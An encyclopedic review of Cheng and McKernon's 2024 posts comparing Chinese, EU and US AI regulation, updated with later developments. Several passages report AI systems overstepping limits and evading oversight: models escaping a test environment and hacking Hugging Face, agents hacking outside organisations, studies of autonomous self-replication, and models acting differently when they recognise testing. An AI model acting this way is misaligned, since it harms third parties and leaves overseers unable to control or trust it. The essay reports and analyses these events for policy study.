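# Deric Cheng's 2024 posts on AI regulation for LessWrong and the EA Forum

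## The posts and their account of how governments regulate AI

Governments began writing rules specifically for artificial intelligence (AI) in the early 2020s and sped up after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By spring 2024, China had issued three sets of binding rules, the European Union was finishing a general AI law, and the United States was relying on a presidential order and chip export controls. Between March and May that year, Deric Cheng and Elliot McKernon compared the three approaches in a series of posts on LessWrong, a discussion site whose readers follow AI risk closely, and on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

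McKernon is a researcher at Convergence Analysis, a non-profit that works to minimise existential risk from AI. Cheng led AI governance research there and later became director of research at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that wants everyone to share in the economic gains from advanced AI, according to Cheng's forum profile. They offered the series as a primer for policymakers, researchers and anyone else who wanted an overview of the field. In the opening post, *AI Incident Reporting*, they also asked readers to point out errors and suggest topics.

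The table lists the nine posts with their dates, bylines and scores as shown on the two forums. Most of this information comes from McKernon's and Cheng's author pages.

| Topic | Date (2024) | Byline on LessWrong | LessWrong points | EA Forum points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 11 March | Cheng, McKernon | 16 | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 19 March | McKernon, Cheng | 22 | 12 |
| Model registries | 22 March | Cheng, McKernon | 9 | 6 |
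| Disclosures | 29 March | McKernon, Cheng | 11 | 12 |
| Discrimination | 4 April | Cheng, McKernon | 7 | 8 |
| Cybersecurity | 25 April | Cheng, McKernon | 8 | 9 |
| Open source | 29 April | McKernon, Cheng | 18 | 14 |
| Structure of regulation | 7 May | Cheng, McKernon | 29 | 32 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards | 10 May | McKernon, Cheng | 7 | 8 |

Cheng is listed first on five posts and McKernon on four. On the EA Forum, McKernon alone signed the final post, *AI and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Hazards* (McKernon 2024), and introduced it as the last in a series of ten. Only nine posts carry the series introduction, however. *A brief review of China's AI industry and regulations*, which McKernon published alone on LessWrong on 14 March, is a possible tenth, but the evidence leans against it. The review lacks the series introduction and refers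 to an "upcoming report" on global AI governance. *AI Safety Evaluations*, published five days later, is numbered two, so the numbering skips the review. The compiled report published in May, *2024 State of AI Regulatory Landscape*, also covers nine topics. The published record doesn't settle the question, but ten may be a round number that nobody corrected, since the earlier posts promised "~10".

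In most of the posts, Cheng and McKernon first explain the topic, often with a precedent from an older industry such as aviation or medicines. They then describe the current rules in China, the EU and the US, and finish with their own judgements and forecasts.

Few people responded to the posts. On LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)* page, their scores ranged from 7 to 29 points by July 2024 and hardly changed afterwards. The nine posts received two comments in total on LessWrong. On the EA Forum, the usual reply was an automatic summary, and the only reply to the structure post is one generated by the EA Forum team's software. The registries post received two comments there, both from Heramb Podar. With so few responses, mistakes could easily go uncorrected, and one about units of computation appears in two of the posts without any reader objecting.

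### The laws the posts compare

Seven texts come up again and again across the series.

- China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms govern systems that rank, filter and personalise content. Providers whose services can sway public opinion must file their algorithms in a state registry within ten days of launch.
- China's 2022 rules on synthetic content, or "deep synthesis", require providers to label generated material and verify the identity of users.
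- China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI extend such duties to chatbots and similar services open to the public, and add requirements for training data.
- The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, bans the uses at the top and places most of its duties on the level below.
- The US export controls of October 2022 restrict China's access to advanced chips, the equipment for making them and the associated expertise.
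- The US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, also from October 2022, sets out five non-binding principles for automated systems.
- President Biden's order on AI of October 2023 (the 2023 Executive Order) told federal agencies to prepare standards and guidance, and required developers of the largest models to report to the government.

Cheng and McKernon write that the EU AI Act was formally adopted in March 2024. The European Parliament approved it that month, but the Council of member states gave final approval only on 21 May, after the last post in the series. The posts use the article numbers from the drafts of the Act.

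### Four ways to classify AI

The post on structure, which Convergence Analysis published on 7 May, is the only one of the nine to address how a government decides what its AI rules apply to. Cheng and McKernon begin with an IBM definition broad enough to cover almost any program trained on data to recognise patterns or make decisions, then describe four ways of sorting such programs.

A government can classify AI systems by application, so that a medical tool falls under health privacy law and a program that filters job applications falls under discrimination law. This approach is intuitive and has plenty of legal precedent, but it leaves gaps when a new use fits no existing category. Large language models make this problem worse because the same model can draft a contract, discuss a diagnosis and screen a job candidate. The EU ran into this while its AI Act was still a draft, and in 2022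 it added a separate category for "general-purpose AI".

Regulators who classify models by compute, the amount of computation used to train them, don't have to guess how the models will be used. More computation and more data generally produce a more capable model, so regulators can concentrate on the largest training runs. Cheng and McKernon add that research advances, algorithm design and data quality also affect how capable a model trained with a given amount of computation is. A fixed compute threshold will therefore correspond to a different level of capability a few years later.

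Cheng and McKernon's third basis for classification is risk level, which has the drawback that somebody has to measure the risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policies do this by testing a model for specific dangerous capabilities. The EU treats certain applications as inherently high-risk, while the 2023 Executive Order used a compute threshold. The last two methods repeat the earlier classifications by application and compute, as Cheng and McKernon partly acknowledge when they say that the strategies may overlap. It would be more accurate to say that regulators care about risk, and that application and compute are two imperfect ways of estimating it.

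China treats AI models as one kind of "algorithm", alongside recommendation feeds and translation features, so its AI rules become part of a larger body of law on digital services. But because China defines "algorithm" so widely, an organisation often has to file several detailed reports for the various algorithms within its systems.

The choice of classification affects what Cheng and McKernon call the point of regulation, the place in the supply chain where a rule applies. A government that classifies AI by compute will focus on chips and data centres, while one that classifies it by use will focus on the companies that offer products to the public. In their two examples, the US regulates sellers and exporters of high-end chips, and the EU regulates organisations that release AI models commercially. They also ask whether the laboratory that built a model, the business that deployed it or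 the customer who used it should be liable when it does harm, but they leave that question open.

### Who enforces the rules, and how much they cover

According to Cheng and McKernon, a single AI regulator can pool expertise and money, hire leading safety researchers, and agree with the laboratories on one framework for general-purpose models. But it may know too little about hospitals, hiring and deepfakes to regulate them all well, and the companies it oversees have only one body to capture. Dividing the work among existing agencies draws on their knowledge of each field, but the agencies may become overstretched, and new problems such as deepfakes may fall under none of them. Agencies may also force new technology into old categories. Cheng and McKernon cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which applied its existing definition of a security to cryptocurrencies and concluded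 that most such projects were unlicensed.

Cheng and McKernon place the EU at the centralised end, with the European AI Office as the leading enforcer, and the US at the decentralised end. EU enforcement is less centralised than they describe, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models but national authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. Cheng and McKernon themselves mention that citizens can complain to a "market surveillance authority", which is a national body.

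They also distinguish between horizontal and vertical laws. A horizontal law covers all uses of AI. It gives companies one clear framework, but legislators risk overreaching in a field they do not yet understand. A vertical law covers one domain, such as recommendation algorithms or deepfakes. Officials can write and enforce it more easily, but it works poorly for technology that crosses domains, and several such laws may contradict one another. Cheng and McKernon treat the EU AI Act as the model of horizontal law and China's three AI regulations as the model of vertical law. Matt Sheehan, a scholar of Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, uses the same terms, and McKernon quotes him at length in *A brief review of China's AI industry and regulations*.

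The EU and China differ less sharply than this contrast suggests. Cheng and McKernon write that a horizontal policy effectively forces every AI model to comply with wide-ranging requirements, but they also report that the EU leaves minimal-risk systems largely unregulated. The Act is a single law for all sectors, but its heaviest duties depend on the sector. China's 2023 measures are also very broad, covering services offered to the public that generate text, images, audio or video. Park (2023) had already divided countries differently, grouping the EU with Canada and Brazil as "horizontal" and the US with the UK, Israel and Switzerland as "context-specific". Park was less sure about China, which Cheng and McKernon use as their example of the contrasting approach, and placed it only "potentially" in the second group.

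*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) argues more broadly that scholars have mostly compared the substance of individual frameworks and paid too little attention to regulatory patterns that recur across countries. It also argues that vagueness about what "AI regulation" means can keep civil society out of lawmaking and increase the risk of regulatory capture. Cheng and McKernon did look for such patterns. Their two labels work as a first description, but they cannot be used to predict which companies a law will burden.

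The account also did not predict China's next step very well. Cheng and McKernon expected the three regulations to lead to a general Artificial Intelligence Law that would unify them, in late 2024 at the earliest. China had no such law by the end of 2024 and continued to issue separate measures. According to the University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*, a set of measures in force since 15 July 2026 calls for an assessment in eight areas, from training data to the protection of minors and the elderly. It also gives app stores an independent duty to review services and provides for fines of up to 200,000 yuan.

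### What each government is after

Cheng and McKernon see three different political aims behind these choices of structure. China's aim, in their view, is social control. All three regulations invoke "Core Socialist Values", and much of the wording is general enough for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, to enforce as it likes. The rules apply mostly to Chinese companies with Chinese users, since the leading American laboratories do not offer their services in China.

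McKernon's own review of China supports a more mixed reading. In McKernon's summary, Sheehan puts information control and political stability first among China's motives, but also lists the effects of AI on ordinary people and the ambition to lead the world in AI. The 2021 rules let users switch off personalised recommendations, and they protect minors, the elderly and workers, including workers whose hours and pay an algorithm sets. These worker protections fit poorly with the structure post's claim that China has given employment a low priority.

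Cheng and McKernon describe the EU's aim as protecting citizens' rights. They cite the Act's ban on social scoring and the uses it treats as high-risk, which include education, hiring, migration and the courts. Companies get few protections and face fines, which they put at 1.5% to 7% of worldwide turnover. (The final text reduced the lower figure to 1%.) Their reading of the EU's aim is well supported, because the Act's definition of high risk refers explicitly to fundamental rights.

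Cheng and McKernon explain US regulation of AI by rivalry with China. They argue that the export controls, which were aimed at China, had legal force, while most other US measures were guidance. But they overstate the case by calling the controls the only binding US action. *AI Model Registries* (Cheng and McKernon, 2024) had already described reporting duties for developers under the 2023 Executive Order. It had also given the US two other goals, to control the risks of frontier models (the most capable general models of their time) and to avoid slowing their development. Rivalry with China explains the chip export controls, but not why American developers should have to send their own government the results of safety tests.

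### The compute threshold

The order set the compute threshold for those reporting duties at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic steps performed in training a model. Cheng and McKernon estimated that GPT-4, then among the most advanced models, had taken about 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, and they concluded that no existing model crossed it. The threshold was lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because of concerns about weapons.

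A further threshold applied to the speed of computing clusters and was set at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at its full theoretical rate, would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Two of the posts confuse total operations with operations per second. Convergence Analysis' *Cybersecurity of Frontier AI Models* gives the training threshold as 10²⁶ operations *per second*, and the structure post by Cheng and McKernon gives FLOP per second as the unit for both training and clusters. Read literally, the rule would cover only a machine a million times faster than the cluster limit, which could finish a 10²⁶-operation training run in one second. The registries post, published earlier, has the units right, so this was probably a drafting error. It still matters in a primer because readers may copy the figure.

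Cheng and McKernon had warned that executive orders cannot allocate new money, which only Congress can do, and that a new president can easily reverse them. President Trump rescinded the 2023 Executive Order, including its reporting thresholds, on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term. The warning about reversal came true in less than nine months and is the clearest success among the structure post's predictions.

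Compute thresholds remain in other laws. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, which is roughly Cheng and McKernon's estimate for GPT-4. The structure post omits this threshold, which makes classifying models by compute look like a uniquely American practice. In the US, the 10²⁶ threshold moved into state law with California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models that reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

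The revenue test addresses a criticism that has become more common since the posts appeared. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. None of the four classifications in the structure post sorts by developer, although the registries post mentions regulating "the entire corporation" as an alternative. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, describes a more general "governance misspecification problem". A rule often relies on a proxy for what the lawmaker cares about, and careless drafting or new technology can make that proxy unreliable. The institute examines compute thresholds as an example. Cheng and McKernon had noticed this weakness when they wrote that algorithms and data affect what compute can achieve, but they did not conclude that a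 threshold needs a procedure for revising it.

### Chips as the point of control

The structure post's most concrete argument is for regulating hardware. Cheng and McKernon write that American companies held 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so the US government could regulate almost the entire supply through a few vendors, distributors and exporters in its jurisdiction. It did so in October 2022 with export controls that restricted sales to China of chips above set levels of processing power and chip-to-chip connection speed. An update in October 2023 added a limit on performance density, which is processing power relative to chip size.

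In a separate April report, *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, Cheng (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department register high-end chips at manufacture and require owners to report transfers. Cheng thought registration would be easy to enforce because two or three vendors dominated the market, but expected allies to resist worldwide reporting of transfers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* later defended a similar idea, comparing registration for chip factories and buyers to the existing US system for controlled medicines.

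A large share of chip sales gives a government power over where chips go, but much less over who uses them, because a customer in one country can rent computing time on machines in another. The Business Times (November 2026) reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres this way, without importing any. US policy had already changed enough for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, to run an initiative tracking it, which Tang and Tran (2026) describe in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with remote use directly. It requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips destined for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November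 2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Regulation still targets hardware, but officials now have to find out who a data centre's customers are, which is harder than counting shipments.

The US has also started regulating models. In 2024 Cheng and McKernon could fairly write that it had little or no binding regulation of how companies design, share or sell them. Two years later, Lawfare reported that the Trump administration was considering stricter oversight because of concern about the hacking abilities of frontier models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, a tool built for chips, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the outcome licensing in practice, even though the executive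 order of the same month disclaims any licensing requirement.

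## Registering models, reporting incidents and labelling AI content

A government has to know which models exist and what they do before it can license them, even informally. Three of the nine posts examine rules that make companies supply such information. Companies inform the government through a model registry around the time of a model's release, and through incident reports after something has gone wrong. Labels and watermarks are for the public, who may come across AI content without recognising it.

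### Filing models with the government

Cheng and McKernon define a model registry as a central government database in which developers must enter an algorithm or AI model, typically before its public release. China's registry, the oldest and broadest they describe, only partly matches this definition, because providers have ten days from launch to file. A provider submits its name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment report. Rules from 2022 and 2023 extended this requirement to systems that generate content. In practice, China was stricter with chatbots. Baidu and several other companies opened theirs to the general public in August 2023 only after regulators had approved them.

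The EU's database covers high-risk systems and requires little beyond contact details. Cheng and McKernon see it mainly as a directory that supports the AI Act's heavier duties. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

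The American version required much more from far fewer companies. Until it was revoked, the 2023 Executive Order required developers above its compute threshold to report regularly on their current and planned training runs and on who held the model's weights, the parameters that training produces. They also had to describe the physical and digital security protecting the runs and weights, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

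Cheng and McKernon argue that the models a government chooses to register are a clear sign of its long-term priorities. China registers systems that can sway opinion or mobilise people, the EU registers uses that could unfairly deprive someone of a job or medical care, and the US registered models based on their scale. Legal powers explain part of this pattern. President Biden had no AI statute, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on supplies for national defence. That law is far better suited to requiring reports about dangerous models than reports about unfair hiring software.

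The EU example is also incomplete. McKernon and Cheng (2024) mention in *AI Disclosures*, published a week later, that developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the criteria. That duty has applied since August 2025, so the EU also tracks frontier models, and began doing so well before most of its high-risk rules take effect.

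Cheng and McKernon also expect later rules to build on registries. Once a government has a list of models, it can require safety tests before release, trace an incident to a particular model or order a dangerous one off the market. They compare this with medicines, for which US and European regulators record ingredients, dosage and adverse effects, require clinical trials before sale and watch for harm afterwards.

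This comparison conflates the power to approve products with the power to list them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep an unsafe drug off the market because new drugs need its approval, and it could not do so with only a list of products. A drug's composition also stays fixed after approval, whereas a developer can retrain a model every few weeks.

Heramb Podar raised that difficulty on the EA Forum the day after Cheng and McKernon published the post. Podar liked registries as a way to log versions and spot jumps in capability, but asked who decides what counts as a new version. Companies could misuse their control over naming, presumably by passing off a new model as an update to an old one. Podar also separated "softer" uses of registry data, such as safety assessments and incident reporting, from "harder" ones, such as bans. Podar thought governments, especially the US,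 would probably prefer the softer uses to avoid holding back innovation.

A longer proposal from Convergence Analysis, *AI Model Registries: A Foundational Tool for AI Governance* (September 2024), deals with both points. McKernon, Gwyn Glasser, Cheng and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield borrow their answer about versions from the FDA, which lets a manufacturer register one medicine in several strengths as a single entry. A developer could group similar models in a "family" and file full details only for the most capable ones. A later version would need a complete new entry if it exceeded the previous best by 20% in parameters, training computation, training data or, for example, score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. Developers would review their entries twice a year. To discourage them from putting every model into one family, the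 strictest requirement on any member would apply to all.

This takes the decision away from companies, but they could still exploit the rule. If each version becomes the new baseline, a developer could release four in a row, each 19% larger than the last, and double the size of its model (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0) without filing a full entry. Comparing each version with the last full entry would prevent this. McKernon and colleagues also suggest a full entry for versions released three years after the original, but they require a new family after two years, which makes the three-year limit redundant.

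On Podar's other question, McKernon and colleagues favour a soft approach to using the data but a hard duty to supply it. They don't want the registry to include licences, mandatory safety standards or compulsory evaluations, because the science behind such requirements is immature. But a developer that failed to register would be fined a percentage of its turnover, and other businesses would have to check that any qualifying model they used was registered. McKernon and colleagues insist that the registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also say it could support later measures including licensing, pauses in development and mandatory off-switches, so a developer would have reason to doubt that assurance.

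### Reporting incidents

In the post on incidents, Convergence Analysis describes two older American systems. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, anyone can confidentially report a near miss or a breach of safety standards to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Aviation workers who report usually get limited immunity, and the system circulates the lessons as non-binding notices. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration relies on enforcement instead. It investigates unsafe practices, injuries and deaths at work and fines employers that break its standards.

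Cheng and McKernon credit the aviation reporting system with a drastic fall in US aviation deaths. This is hard to prove, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades. Their point about incentives is more convincing, since people report their own mistakes more readily to a body that won't punish them.

The rules they found in China and the EU were closer to the enforcement model. A Chinese draft of December 2023 sorted cybersecurity incidents into four grades and required operators to report the top three within one hour. An incident could reach that level if it:

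- put critical information infrastructure out of action for over half an hour, or cut off its main function for over two hours;
- affected the work and life of more than 10% of the people in a city-level region;
- disrupted water, energy, heating or transport for more than 100,000 people; or
- caused direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, about $694,000.

The draft did not mention frontier models, but an AI failure with any of these effects would have counted.

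The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The clause on rights makes this broader than the Chinese list, because a biased hiring tool could qualify without any physical damage. Companies also get much longer to report. According to the law firm Freshfields, the limit is usually 15 days after a provider learns of an incident, but two days in some urgent cases.

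Under Article 73 of the final EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems report incidents to the national market surveillance authorities. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the European AI Office. Cheng and McKernon write that these reports go to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which is wrong for almost every company because the Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

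Convergence Analysis forecast that the US, EU and China would all require reporting of severe AI incidents within two to three years (March 2026 to March 2027). The requirement could be part of rules on cybersecurity, health care or another subject. China qualifies on that generous reading because the Cyberspace Administration issued final measures on cybersecurity incidents in September 2025, effective that November. The measures keep the one-hour reporting limit for operators of critical infrastructure but give most other companies four hours.

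The EU partly fits the forecast. The duty to report to the AI Office has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Article 73 was also due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules it depends on. Article 73 will therefore probably have little effect before December 2027, which is too late for the forecast.

In the US, the forecast has come true in California but not at the federal level, where Congress has passed no general requirement to report AI incidents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety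 incidents.

But some federal agencies collect reports in their own fields. Since 2021, the road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. If that counts, the US had partly met Cheng and McKernon's forecast almost three years before they made it, so the forecast was worded too loosely to be much of a test.

They considered such laws a bare minimum and said AI lacked a confidential, non-punitive reporting system like aviation's, any reporting of near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and any credible proposal for international coordination.

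In October 2024 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, set up an exchange through which organisations share anonymised reports of AI incidents, mainly security failures. This partly filled the gap in confidential reporting, but MITRE cannot offer the immunity that gave aviation workers a strong reason to report.

International coordination was further along than Cheng and McKernon thought. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, had launched a public monitor of AI incidents in November 2023. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission sought to align EU reports with that monitor and with the OECD's common reporting framework.

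Near misses remain the largest gap in incident reporting. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. Their worry is plausible because the Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm. If OpenAI had stopped its models just before they reached Hugging Face, regulators could have learned almost as much from the event, but OpenAI probably would not have had to report it.

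By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has also asked the two companies how many incidents there were and where the EU was affected. The Commission would not need to ask for the number if it received a report of every incident.

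California's SB 53 goes a little further, counting it as a critical safety incident when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The law excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

### Marking content for the public

McKernon and Cheng compare disclosures about AI with nutrition labels and warnings about side effects. They overstate the EU's rule on disclosing training data. The EU AI Act requires a public summary of the content used in training, not a list of every copyrighted work. Most of their analysis, though, is about marking AI-generated content.

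A label is a mark that people can see, such as the five coloured squares in the corner of images from OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Anyone can crop it out. A watermark is a signal that software can detect. It is robust if it survives ordinary changes and deliberate attacks, semi-robust if it survives only ordinary changes, and fragile if any minor change destroys it. A fragile watermark can still be useful, because its disappearance reveals tampering.

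Their worked example alters the least significant bit of a number. In binary, 73 is 1001001, or 64 + 8 + 1. Changing the last digit gives 1001000, or 72. If the number is the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, nobody will see the difference, but software can read the final digit as one bit of a hidden message. A greyscale image of a million pixels has room for a million such bits. The technique is fairly fragile, because ordinary compression changes these final digits and can erase the message.

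More robust watermarking techniques, such as those based on the discrete cosine transform, adjust the broader patterns of light and dark in an image and can survive compression, noise and filters. But these deeper changes are easier to detect, so the watermark is less secure against someone trying to read the hidden information.

McKernon and Cheng conclude that marks are cheap to add, and that a watermark can identify the model behind harmful content, which lets authorities hold the model's developer to account. But motivated users can usually remove marks, so McKernon and Cheng recommend marking as one layer of protection, alongside public education. They are inconsistent about how hard watermarks are to remove, calling modern ones robust in one passage and potentially fragile in another.

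As evidence that compliance may be low, they cite a 2020 survey in which only 11.8% of a subset of leading UK websites complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The survey examined only consent pop-ups, so it didn't measure compliance with the rest of the law.

They also wrote that legislators and AI laboratories were not seriously considering hidden marks in text. This claim was already doubtful in March 2024, because the draft AI Act covered text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, had also described a workable method, which makes a model favour words that a secret key selects. A detector can then check whether those words appear too often. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported that by August 2026 Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its Claude models.

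China, the EU and California have now passed laws requiring AI content to be marked. A 2023 bill in the US Congress would have required a fixed disclaimer on all AI output, but it lapsed.

| | Start date | Hidden mark | Visible label | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | Required in the file's metadata | Required where content could mislead the public | Covered |
| EU | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Required, with a means of detection | Required for deepfakes and some text on public matters | Covered |
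| California | 2 August 2026, postponed from 1 January | Required of providers with more than a million monthly users | Providers must offer users the option | Not covered |

China's compulsory hidden mark is stored in metadata, the descriptive information saved with a file, so a screenshot doesn't copy it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are stricter. Providers' tools should identify AI content after both common alterations and adversarial attacks, as far as technically feasible. The Commission accepts less robust metadata marks only in narrow cases, such as navigation systems in cars. Providers must also make a means of detection available to people who see the content. McKernon and Cheng say little about detection, although nobody can trace content to a model without it.

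The EU's grace period for older systems ended only on 2 December 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well companies comply. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller firms (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

McKernon and Cheng were right that "AI-generated" has no clear boundary. Photoshop can "uncrop" a photograph by generating content beyond the original frame, and AI also helps to build video games and virtual reality. People who use such tools may not know whether the rules apply to them. The draft Act already exempted standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the original material, and the final text keeps that exemption.

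The European Commission's later guidelines treat virtual reality as video, with exceptions for some live interactive sessions, and count work that mixes human and AI material as synthetic. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that captions, source code and AI translations are exempt. Uncropping probably needs a mark because it adds things the camera never recorded, while a simple brightness adjustment probably does not. Many edits fall between these two. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "substantially" means.

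McKernon and Cheng had hoped that watermarks would help trace sexual deepfakes to the model that made them. The EU has gone beyond marking these images. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems intended to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. A watermark might still help investigators, but it does little for the person pictured, who is harmed even when every viewer knows the image is fake.

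## Testing models for safety and for discrimination

Labels and registries show a government which AI systems exist, but a law that demands safe or fair models also needs a way to measure safety and fairness. *AI Safety Evaluations* covers tests for dangerous behaviour, and the post on discrimination partly covers tests for bias. Both posts conclude that no adequate or accepted tests exist.

### From finding a password to copying a model

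McKernon and Cheng sort evaluations by what they assess. A safety evaluation estimates how likely a model is to cause harm, often through red-team tests. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and an alignment evaluation examines what it would do given its goals. Capability tests were the most advanced in 2024, partly because companies used them in advertising. Safety was harder to test because, as Convergence Analysis points out, two people with different aims and skills could get very different results from GPT-4.

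Their main example is an early test by METR, a research non-profit, of whether AI could copy itself and survive without human help. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined this as an AI's ability to make money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines and switch strategies when one fails. They built four agents, each a language model connected to a program that carried out its commands. Three used GPT-4 and one used Anthropic's Claude.

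Each agent attempted 12 tasks. All four found a password stored in a file system, but none completed the phishing task, which was to trick a consenting student into giving up a university login. One agent researched a different person with the student's name, built an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page and then got stuck in a loop while looking for somewhere to host it. The agents fully completed the task in 9 of their 48 attempts, and no agent succeeded at any of eight of the 12 tasks.

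McKernon and Cheng present this as a way to assess safety, but it was a capability test. When a model refused a task, the human overseers replaced the refusal with a statement of willingness and let the model continue, because they wanted to know what it could do regardless of its inclinations. Kinniment and colleagues warned that the results could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models.

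They were right to be cautious. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on simplified parts of the process, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though models still struggled with the later stages. By May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had shown models completing the whole process on deliberately vulnerable test machines. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Both copied a freely available model because they had no access to their own weights. The test machines had no layered defences, so the success rate on a well-protected network would presumably be much lower.

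### Whether adequate tests exist

McKernon and Cheng argue that legislators cannot require developers to pass adequate tests for advanced AI because no such tests exist. In their view, regulatory agencies lack the staff and skill to develop them, and AI laboratories have a conflict of interest, so the world needs more independent evaluators within five years (by March 2029).

Tests were scarce in 2024. There are now many more, but models outgrow them quickly. METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that an AI agent completes half the time. METR runs an agent on more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. For this to work, the set must include enough long tasks that the agent fails. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026)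 described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Saturation matters for regulation because a model's failure on a test is useful evidence that it is safe. A model that cannot do the component tasks of replication probably cannot replicate, and UK AISI uses its own test to make this inference. When a model passes every test, there is no such evidence, and nobody knows how much further its abilities go. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), the best models of early 2026 could reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks.

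Tests may also be a poor guide to behaviour in the real world. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could make AI hard to control. They could not confidently extend any of the results beyond the experiments. They rated the evidence on replication "speculative" because the two studies of it had conflicting results. Their review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so its findings may not apply to the newest ones. But they argue that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly, and if so, more government spending will not close this gap.

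A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs that models were deliberately underperforming and found none, but in a few cases models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently.

McKernon and Cheng warned that without good evaluations, governments would probably learn of catastrophic risks from a near miss or a disaster. Testing can also cause such an incident, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

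### What legislators required anyway

The second step of the argument, that legislators cannot require tests until good ones exist, proved too strong. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The Act doesn't name a test, so the required methods can change as the science improves. But this will also make it hard for regulators to prove that a developer chose an inadequate test.

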